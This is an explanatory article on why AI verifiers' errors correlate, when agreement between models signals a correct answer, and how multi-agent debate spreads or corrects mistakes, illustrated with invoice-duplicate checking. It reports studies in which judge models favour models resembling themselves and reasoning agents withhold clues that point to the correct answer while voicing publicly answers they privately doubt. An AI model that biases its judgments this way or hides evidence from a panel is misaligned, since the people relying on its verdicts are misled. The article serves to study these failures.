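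The same team had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A verifier that resembles the invoice agent may therefore overrate the agent's list as well as duplicate other verifiers' votes.

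### Why models share errors

Differences in item difficulty make verifiers' errors correlated even when the verifiers have nothing else in common. The verifiers in the earlier example are right 95% of the time on most pairs but only 20% of the time on the misleading fifth. Two of them are both wrong on 13% of all pairs, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, so $\phi$ is 0.56 and nine of them provide 1.6 effective votes.

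The share of the measured correlation that comes from item difficulty depends on how researchers define difficulty. Kohli's prediction for independent judges accounted for difficulty by grouping items by how much the human labellers disagreed. This explained 6.8% of the accuracy gap on the main set, or 13.5% with finer groups. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to how hard an item is for models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) instead estimated difficulty from the models' answers, using the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had analysed. Most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

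This doesn't show that the models are independent, because a question that all models get wrong because of a shared training flaw also looks hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted their model to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only when they added other developers' models, which got some of the same questions right. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. On Helm, they could not tell the two explanations apart. On Hugging Face, models with common contributors or development methods clustered together, and differences between subjects did not explain the clustering, which suggests that shared development has some effect.

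Flawed tests make models' errors look more correlated than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer because the test was flawed.

Researchers have isolated the effect of training most directly by comparing versions of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested the Tulu 3 models before and after preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes preferred answers more likely. The error correlation between separate runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%. Each trial had only 50 questions, from a test built around common misconceptions. More importantly, the comparison used repeated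 runs of the same model, so it shows that this training makes a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, but not that it makes models from different companies err alike.

The evidence on data and architecture is weaker. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studied simple models trained on shared data and systems built on shared large models. It found that sharing makes outcomes more uniform but doesn't fully explain the uniformity. The architecture effect in the Hugging Face regression comes from observing existing models, and those with the same architecture may also share training data and methods. Goel and colleagues found that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They also found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models trained to follow instructions, but did not establish a cause.

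The link with capability also lacks a tested mechanism. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and underlying value. The remaining parts were more correlated between more capable models, while sharing a provider had no detectable effect. With only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a moderate provider effect.

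Correlated errors weaken a panel's vote whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If models accept the cleaning supplier's equal monthly bills as duplicates because of how their developers trained them, a differently trained model may not make the same mistake. If the payment records don't show what each bill was for, every model will struggle, and the company needs the invoices.

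### What models from different providers add

Models from several providers give more independent votes than repeated runs of one model. Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers and found a mean error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten verifiers would supply about 1.4 effective votes if they all ran the same model and 2.2 if they ran different ones. Ten copies of one model given different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, supplied 2.05 effective votes, nearly as many as different models.

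The gain from mixing providers is smaller when the alternative is different models from the same provider. In Kohli's panel, the two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for seven of the nine judges. Models from different companies can even give nearly identical wrong answers. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

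Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes, because these also depend on how often each verifier is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two influences. If two verifiers have false-acceptance rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and $\phi$ is their error correlation on wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs that both accept is

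$$\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \phi\sqrt{\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)\,\alpha_2(1-\alpha_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each verifier has a false-acceptance rate of 20% and the correlation is 0.375, both accept 10% of the wrong outputs. Cutting the correlation to 0.25 reduces this to 8%. Halving both false-acceptance rates while keeping the correlation at 0.375 reduces it to 4.4%.

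Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on true and false claims. They judged each model partly by probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the mean error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

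In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), pairing Claude Opus 4.6 with a model from a different provider did improve document and code review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that Opus had produced. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored no higher than same-model reviews.

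The company can choose a second verifier by testing candidates on pairs whose status it has already confirmed. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items. Suppose the company has 100 known false pairs and its current verifier accepts 20 of them. A candidate from the same provider accepts 15, including 12 of those 20. A candidate from another provider accepts 30, including 13 of the 20. If the company requires both verifiers to accept, 12 false pairs get through with the first candidate and 13 with the second, even though the second candidate's errors are much less correlated with the current verifier's (0.38 against 0.63).

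## When agreement between models indicates a correct answer

Correlated errors make agreement between models weaker evidence of a correct answer, but not worthless. Two experiments from 2026 show how much its value varies. In one, voting did not consistently improve results on questions that no program can check. In the other, agreement between different models was an excellent indicator of the right answer on mathematics problems but a poor one on science questions.

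### Five voting rules on yes-or-no questions

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers. The questions included 100 factual questions (BoolQ), 100 common-sense questions (Com2Sense), 100 forecasts of events later than the models' training data, and 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. The researchers then combined the answers using five rules, both within each model and across all five models.

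The simplest rule takes the majority answer. Two others use the confidence a model gives with each answer. One picks the most confident answer, and the other adds up the confidence on each side. The remaining two also use the models' predictions of what share of models would answer yes. One gives more weight to answers that the models predicted would be popular, and the other picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than predicted.

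The surprisingly popular rule is designed for cases where only a minority knows the truth. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% say yes and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect 80% to say yes. On average, people predict that 92% will say yes, but only 80% do, so the rule picks "no", which is correct. This works only if some voters know the answer and expect most others to get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models seldom divide this way. The models' predictions followed the vote whether or not the vote was right.

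The table compares the average accuracy of one answer with the accuracy of a majority of 25, at the higher randomness setting.

| One answer → majority of 25 (%) | Factual | Common sense | Forecasts | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 → 61 | not reported | 53 → 54 | 27 → 29 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74 → 80 | 63 → 39 | 50 → 49 | 10 → 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80 → 80 | 65 → 41 | 49 → 45 | 12 → 9 |
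| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 77 | 52 → 28 | 50 → 50 | 28 → 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 → 70 | 76 → 77 | 52 → 52 | 21 → 20 |

None of the other rules did consistently better, and pooling all five models didn't help either. But with only 100 questions, the accuracy figures are uncertain by 8 to 10 percentage points either way, so a gain of three or four points could easily have gone undetected.

Two columns need particular caution. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions chosen because leading models had failed them, which helps explain why the models do much worse than a coin toss on it. The large drops on common-sense questions are also suspicious. GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer was right so much less often than its single answers that the right answer must have received nearly 40% of the votes, on average, on the questions where it lost. The winner of such close votes should often change when the model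 answers again, but across the common-sense set it changed between the two randomness settings in only 1.5% of cases. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the program read or counted the answers.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree when no knowledge could help them answer. They showed the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached about 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from their overall letter preferences and 1 is perfect agreement. Models can therefore agree without sharing any relevant knowledge. The test can't show how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way, because real questions contain information that models can use to choose an answer.

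### Choosing among twelve solutions

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used agreement to choose among finished solutions. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and a program chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most of their answers. The paper compared this method with self-consistency, which here means taking the most common answer among Qwen's twelve.

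| Question set | Questions | Self-consistency | Agreement between models | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
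| GPQA (science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, the panel chose a correct candidate on every problem where at least one of the twelve was correct, which is the best any method of choosing among them could do.

That result is 17 right answers against 11. The panel won on six problems and lost on none, which would happen once in 64 times if the two methods were equally likely to win each of those six. Liu's own test gives a lower probability, 0.001, but the 95% intervals for the two accuracies are wide, at 40–73% and 20–53%. The 7-point gain on OlympiadBench is smaller but was measured on 674 problems. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates instead, agreement again raised accuracy by 20 points on AIME 2024 and by nearly 5 on OlympiadBench.

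Some of the advantage could come from consulting models that are better at mathematics than Qwen. To test this, Liu compared panels of two to four different models with panels of the same size made by resampling one model, averaging over the same four models to equalise accuracy. Using different models added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but the effect on AIME 2025 and GPQA was between −0.8 and +3.6 points. The best evidence that difference itself helps, rather than better models, therefore comes from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

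The choice of models also affected accuracy. Four models answering AIME 2024 directly got 70% right by majority vote. Leaving out either Claude or Kimi reduced this to 50%, and leaving out either Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

### The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer

No voting rule can detect a mistake that all the models make in the same way. Liu estimates how often this happens from four quantities: the number of models $M$, their average accuracy $a$, their average error correlation $\phi$, and the chance $s$ that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that the others also tend to give. The chance that all of them give that answer is

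$$F = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)\,d + j}{d + j}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{\phi} - 1$$

The product is the chance that every model is wrong. Its first factor is the chance that one model is wrong, and each later factor is the chance that the next model is wrong given that all the previous ones were. The term $s^M$ is the chance that their wrong answers are all the same.

Suppose four models each calculate how much the company has overpaid one supplier. Each is right 80% of the time and their error correlation is 0.4, so $d$ is 1.5. The four factors are 0.20, 0.52, 0.66 and 0.73, so all four models are wrong 5.0% of the time, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. Suppose also that half of all mistakes produce the same wrong total, because the model has counted the regular monthly bills as duplicates. Then $s^4$ is 0.0625, and all four models agree on that total about 0.3%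 of the time. But if the company asks only whether a pair is a duplicate, there is only one possible wrong answer, so $s$ is 1 and the models agree on it 5.0% of the time.

The formula overestimates how often models share a wrong answer when several wrong answers are popular. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, it predicted that all four models would share a wrong answer on 41% of questions, but they did so on 14.3%. Liu therefore replaced $s^M$ with $s_1^M + s_2^M + \dots$, using one term for each popular wrong answer, and the prediction fell to 15.5%.

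Liu attributes the panel's weak result on GPQA to misconceptions about science that the models share. The panel did agree on a wrong answer for 3.0% of GPQA questions and none of the AIME problems. But it also did so for 4.0% of OlympiadBench problems and still gained 7 points over self-consistency there, so shared wrong answers can't be the main reason it gained so little on GPQA.

### Why the results differ

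The answer format explains part of the disagreement between the two experiments. Mistaken votes can split between wrong answers on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but not on two-option questions, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nevertheless regard as the most favourable setting for voting.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found a similar contrast within one family of models. Participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Agreement among the 50 predicted a correct majority better on AIME (rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59) than on four-option GPQA questions (0.20 to 0.38). When at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The two tests differ in subject as well as format, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect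 of format.

Wrong answers can cluster on a single answer even when the questions are free-form. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH collection and examined the problems where the most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. On AIME the range was 20% to 63%. These figures overstate how concentrated wrong answers usually are, because a wrong answer is more likely to be the most common one when mistakes cluster on it.

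Asking the same model again often adds very little. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared GPT-5's first answer with its majority answer from five attempts on 1,037 law-school admission questions. The vote corrected 18 answers and made no correct answer wrong. When models missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. These did not become rarer in larger models, although other errors did. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one of these repeated errors. A second model can therefore expose errors that resampling the first would not.

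Grading may explain more of the GPQA result than the subject matter does. Liu describes the test as multiple choice, marked by letter, but the six unanimous errors the study examines are written answers. Two of the six were correct, but the grading program didn't recognise their wording. In a third, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kJ per mole, where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. Another was a clear shared mistake, in which all four models made the same simplifying assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

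The panel's accuracy of about 36% is also strangely low. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested a large pool of models on GPQA, and the best one answered 84.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On a smaller set of questions without the answer options, the best score was 77%. If Liu's program often failed to recognise equivalent answers, it would have marked right answers wrong and also missed agreement between models.

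### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen studied 67 models from 21 providers to find out how much combining them could improve accuracy. If every model in a pool is wrong about a question, a rule that picks one of their answers must be wrong too. The all-wrong rate, $\beta$, is the share of questions on which this happens, so no such rule can be right more often than $1-\beta$. This limit applies to majority votes and to programs that choose the most suitable model for each question, but not to methods that produce a new answer.

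Researchers more often report how strongly the errors of pairs of models are correlated, but this doesn't determine the all-wrong rate. Chen's proof uses a small example, which can be written as two panels of three models answering four questions:

| | Panel A: models that are wrong | Panel B: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Question 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
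| Question 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both panels, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so every error correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is zero in panel A and 25% in panel B. A low all-wrong rate doesn't guarantee a good vote. On every question, at least one model in panel A is right, but the majority is right on only a quarter of the questions. Panel B's majority is right on three quarters, the most that any choice among its answers could achieve.

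Chen measured these all-wrong rates:

| Question set | Models | Questions | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | 67 | 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA without options | 18 | 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| GPQA with options | 52 | 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 200 | 3.0% | 1.1–6.4% |

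The programming figure is based on only five questions that every model failed. The figure for GPQA without options depends on how many of the five model judges had to approve an answer. It was 3.8% when one approval was enough and 24.1% when all five were required.

Multiple-choice questions produce low all-wrong rates partly because at least one model in a large pool will probably guess right. Such a guess raises the theoretical limit but has little practical use, because nothing distinguishes it from the wrong answers. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing one of 15 models for each question. The most successful captured 9% of the possible gain over the best single model, and the uncertainty range included zero.

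A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1% on MATH-500, less than half the measured rate. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models but fell further short as the pool grew. Chen attributes this to a few questions that every model gets wrong, however large the pool. The company would face the same problem if some second payments went through a subsidiary whose records the agents can't see. Liu's formula also uses pairwise correlations to calculate the chance that all models are wrong, so it could underestimate that chance for large panels.

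### A majority of 15 models on Colombian law

A majority vote can be wrong on many questions that at least one model answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

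Majority voting can help someone who doesn't know which model is best. In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and the vote did better than eleven of them. A company that chose one of the models at random would have gained about ten percentage points, on average, by using the vote instead. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

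A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best model, partly because the models differ in accuracy. Chen tested all 455 panels of three from the pool of 15 models, and on the harder questions the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. When the models had similar accuracy, a vote among three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the best one.

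The models' mistakes on Colombian law were also concentrated. When models answered a question wrongly, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. Chance explains part of that figure, because two models guessing among three wrong options would average 67%. *FinExam-10K* (2026) compares the concentration of wrong votes with chance on 369 hard finance questions. On the median question, one option received 92.3% of the wrong votes, against 60.5% expected from random choice, though examiners deliberately base wrong options on plausible mistakes.

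All 15 models got the same five questions wrong, and several of these failures were at least partly due to the question itself. One question relied on a government resolution that the models had not received. Another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Agreement on such questions is weak evidence of which answer is right, and a better panel of models would not necessarily do better.

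### Measuring agreement on a labelled sample

Agreement is most informative when the models have the evidence they need, are similarly accurate, and could give many different wrong answers. The company can influence how many wrong answers are possible through the question it asks. If two models from different developers independently calculate that a supplier was overpaid by $18,432.16, unrelated mistakes are unlikely to have produced the same total. The models may still have made the same mistake, such as counting all the cleaning bills as duplicates. The company can measure how often this happens by testing the models on cases it has already settled.

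Suppose the company takes 300 pairs that its staff have checked against bank and supplier statements, and records each of four models' verdicts before any vote. If all four agree on 220 pairs and are wrong about six of them, the error rate of a unanimous verdict is 2.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 unanimous verdicts with no mistakes. In Liu's experiment, four models agreed on 16 AIME problems and were right every time, but that record is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%.

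Models that are all wrong on a yes-or-no question must have given the same answer, so the same six pairs out of 300 give an all-wrong rate of 2.0%, with an interval of 0.7% to 4.3%. If the best single model is right on 94% of the pairs, choosing among the four models' verdicts can add at most about four points, or about five if the all-wrong rate is at the lower end of the interval. Chen recommends doing this calculation before paying to build a system for combining models. The company should pick the best model on one half of the sample and measure its accuracy on the other half, because a model chosen for its score on a sample tends to look better on that sample than it is.

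For answers such as totals, the company can also measure how far mistakes scatter. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses a "collision index", the chance that two wrong answers picked at random from those given to one question are the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give answer $a$. If eight of ten wrong totals are identical and the other two are unique, $C$ is $56/90$, or 0.62. If all ten differ, $C$ is zero. The study applies the index to repeated answers from one model, but the company can also calculate it across models. A high value means that the most common answer may well be a shared mistake.

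The sample has to resemble the cases the company will later decide by vote, including misleading ones such as the cleaning supplier's equal monthly bills. It should also include pairs that staff found independently of the agent, so that the company can measure how often the models reject a duplicate that the agent missed.

The company can find some shared errors without labels by giving verifiers two claims of which exactly one must be true, as Gorbett and colleagues do. For the invoices, the claims could be that two payments settle the same invoice and that they settle different ones. A verifier that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two verifiers both do so, they have accepted the same false claim. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and at least 11% could be proved false from contradictions alone. The method gives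 only a minimum, because it misses errors when models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

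## What happens when verifiers see each other's verdicts

Many systems let verifiers read one another's verdicts and reasons and then vote again. This can spread an important observation from one verifier to the others, but it can also spread a mistake. Either way, agreement in the later vote is weaker evidence than agreement among verifiers that never communicated.

### A multi-round protocol, step by step

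Researchers call this kind of exchange multi-agent debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version, in which three copies of one model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives its own answer, along with the other two copies' answers and reasoning, and answers again. After three such exchanges, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

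For the invoices, five verifiers would each record a verdict on a pair of payments, with a reason. A program would then send each verifier the other four verdicts and reasons, and each would keep or change its own verdict. The program also needs a rule for when to stop. *A Hashgraph-Inspired Consensus Mechanism for Reliable Multi-Model Reasoning* (Ogunsina and Ogunsina, 2025) proposes that models from different developers keep exchanging answers until they agree unanimously or with high confidence. The paper describes this design but does not report test results.

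Waiting for unanimity is risky because debate tends to produce it whether or not the answer is right. Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates. By the end, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone. Long debates also seem to add little accuracy. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), ten mixed teams of small models were right 84.6% of the time with one round of answers and 87.2% with two, and further rounds didn't improve accuracy. The company could therefore stop after one exchange and send any pair the verifiers still disagree on to a clerk.

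### How an objection or an error spreads

Suppose four of the five verifiers accept the cleaning supplier's March and April payments as duplicates because the amounts are equal. The fifth has opened the contract and points out that the fee is the same every month. A simple vote would wrongly treat the payments as duplicates, 4–1. If the other four read the objection and check the contract, they can correct their verdicts.

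An error can spread in the same way. Suppose an invoice is entered twice, once as "INV-1047" and once as "1047", and the five verifiers post their verdicts in a shared thread as they finish. The first rejects the pair as a duplicate because the invoice numbers differ. The second is leaning towards accepting it but has doubts about the numbers and follows the first. The third and fourth accept the pair, and the fifth independently misreads the numbers and rejects it. The panel therefore wrongly rejects the pair by 3–2. If the second verifier had voted before seeing the first verdict, the panel would have accepted the pair by 3–2. In another round of voting, the third and fourth verifiers may also switch to rejecting the pair, which would make the wrong verdict unanimous.

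Even moderate deference can more than double the majority's error rate. Suppose five verifiers would each be right 80% of the time on their own, but four of them see the first one's verdict, and any that would have disagreed with it adopts it 30% of the time. The majority is then right 99.0% of the time when the first verdict is right, but only 40.7% of the time when it is wrong, compared with 81.9% if the others had not seen it. The majority's error rate rises from 5.8% to 12.6%.

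Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win over a mistaken majority. In their model, an agent whose own answer differs from the visible majority's states the majority's answer anyway with probability $c$. Having done so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability $a$. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider when it sees disagreement, and $\gamma$ is the net rate at which this moves agents towards the right answer. When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the correct minority grows only if

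$$(1-c)\,\gamma > c\,a, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 0.5, the minority can grow only if agents hide their disagreement less than 29% of the time. If $a$ is 0.1 instead, the limit rises to 67%, because agents that conform in public usually keep their own answer and can state it later.

To estimate these rates for nine language models, Mansuri and colleagues compared what each agent posted with what it answered when told that nobody would see the reply. Discussion helped less the further $c$ rose above the limit. When the researchers forced agents to always state the majority's answer, the benefit almost disappeared. Forcing agents to always state their own answer helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

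Batra and colleagues measured how much independence copies of a model lose when they debate. They compared debate with a control in which each copy reconsidered its answer equally often without seeing the others' answers. Across three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, debate raised the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, three debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. When a 2–1 split became unanimous in the shorter debates, the copies settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

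### When a direct check corrects only one agent

If agents copy one another, an agent that has been corrected may pick up the others' mistake again. Gupta (2026) studied this problem in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, using a shared record of 16 slots, each holding one of two values. At an ordinary step, an agent reads three random slots and writes the value it considers right into a random slot. At a checking step, a program looks up the true value and writes it into a random slot.

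Suppose each agent reads three reports and always follows the majority. If a share $x$ of the slots is wrong, the next value an agent writes is wrong with probability $3x^2 - 2x^3$. This probability is 35% when 40% of the slots are wrong and 65% when 60% are wrong, so errors tend to die out below one half and spread above it. If 14 of the 16 slots start out wrong, nine checks bring the expected number of wrong slots just below half, but the record then recovers only 52% of the time. A 95% chance of recovery takes 23 checks, because some checks land on slots that are already right and because chance can push the share of wrong slots back above half.

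Gupta tested this with GPT-4.1 mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano in 108 episodes. Each episode started with 14 wrong slots and ran for 128 steps, 12 of which were checks. The checks came at the start, at regular intervals or at the end.

| Share of slots wrong at the end | Majority model's prediction | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at the start | 29.8% | 33.7% | 51.4% |
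| Checks at regular intervals | 69.2% | 59.7% | 42.4% |
| Checks at the end | 45.8% | 45.5% | 30.6% |

The experiment doesn't establish that any schedule is best. Gupta compared early and late checks with evenly spaced ones for each language model, and all four adjusted intervals for the difference include zero. For GPT-4.1 mini, early checks left 26 percentage points fewer wrong slots than evenly spaced ones, but the interval runs from 54 points fewer to 3.5 points more. The majority model describes mini much better than nano. When two of three reports were wrong, mini followed the wrong majority in 95 of 96 trials and nano in 60.

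The results for late checks look better than they are, because Gupta measured the record immediately afterwards. With GPT-4.1 mini, almost every slot was wrong by the time the checks began. Twelve random checks miss about 46% of the slots, since $(15/16)^{12}$ is 0.46, which leaves the record close enough to the tipping point that later updates could make it either more right or more wrong. Early checks more often led to a uniform record, though not always a correct one. Of mini's 18 records with early checks, eleven ended entirely right and six entirely wrong.

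The agents in this experiment could read only one another's reports, so following the majority was reasonable. Verifiers that can open the payment records would do better to check them. Gupta points out that a system doesn't need a schedule if it can look up the true value once and write it into every slot. Likewise, if the bank statement settles whether the company paid twice, the company should replace the panel's verdict with that answer rather than correct one verifier and let the vote continue.

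### Eight models reviewing conference papers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared AI reviewers with the human reviewers of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual models' scores matched human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' did. But a panel of eight models from different families scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. All eight models together missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

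Reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but not closer to human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026), a news report on the study. In another test, nine models acted as the official who makes the final decision on a paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Part of that difference is expected because the conferences had based their decisions on the human reviews.

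The study uses human judgment as its standard throughout, and human judgment can be wrong. If a model found a real flaw that every human reviewer had missed, it got no credit on the main measure of missed weaknesses. Discussion among people can also increase agreement within a group without increasing agreement between groups. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes an experiment in which grant reviewers on the same panel agreed more after discussion, while separate panels agreed less with each other. In another experiment, covering 65 medical grant proposals, two panels agreed with each other equally well whether they discussed the proposals or just averaged their reviewers' scores.

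### Where discussion raises accuracy

Discussion has the clearest advantage when each verifier holds different evidence. Mansuri and colleagues divided the clues for several sets of questions among their agents. Discussion brought large gains on HiddenBench. In that test, an agent can eliminate one of the options using a clue that only it has seen, so it has solid grounds for disagreeing with the others. The gains were small on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, and on a set of medical diagnoses in which most private clues were neutral.

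Agents don't always share the evidence that matters. On a similar task, models that reason before answering tended to post clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion. If one verifier has the bank statement and another has the supplier's statement, the company would do better to give both documents to both verifiers than to rely on them to mention what matters.

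The benefit is much smaller when every agent has the same information. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which tested 23 small models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics (GSM8K), 6.6 on general knowledge (MMLU) and 5.7 on common-sense questions (CSQA). It had no advantage over a majority vote among nine separate answers from the same model, which used the same computing budget.

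Some of the apparent benefit of debate also comes from the chance to think again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 45.9% after they read one another's reasoning, and to 42.2% when they reconsidered alone. But the accuracy of the majority vote over all the questions rose from 76.2% to 77.4% in both cases, and debate used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process). Batra and colleagues found similarly small gains on a mixture of knowledge, moral and safety questions. Debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the initial vote for two of their models, and the result for the third was inconclusive.

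Debate improves on a vote only if it overturns wrong majorities more often than right ones. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Agents reversed a wrong consensus less often, but those reversals contributed most to final accuracy.

### Telling helpful revisions from harmful ones

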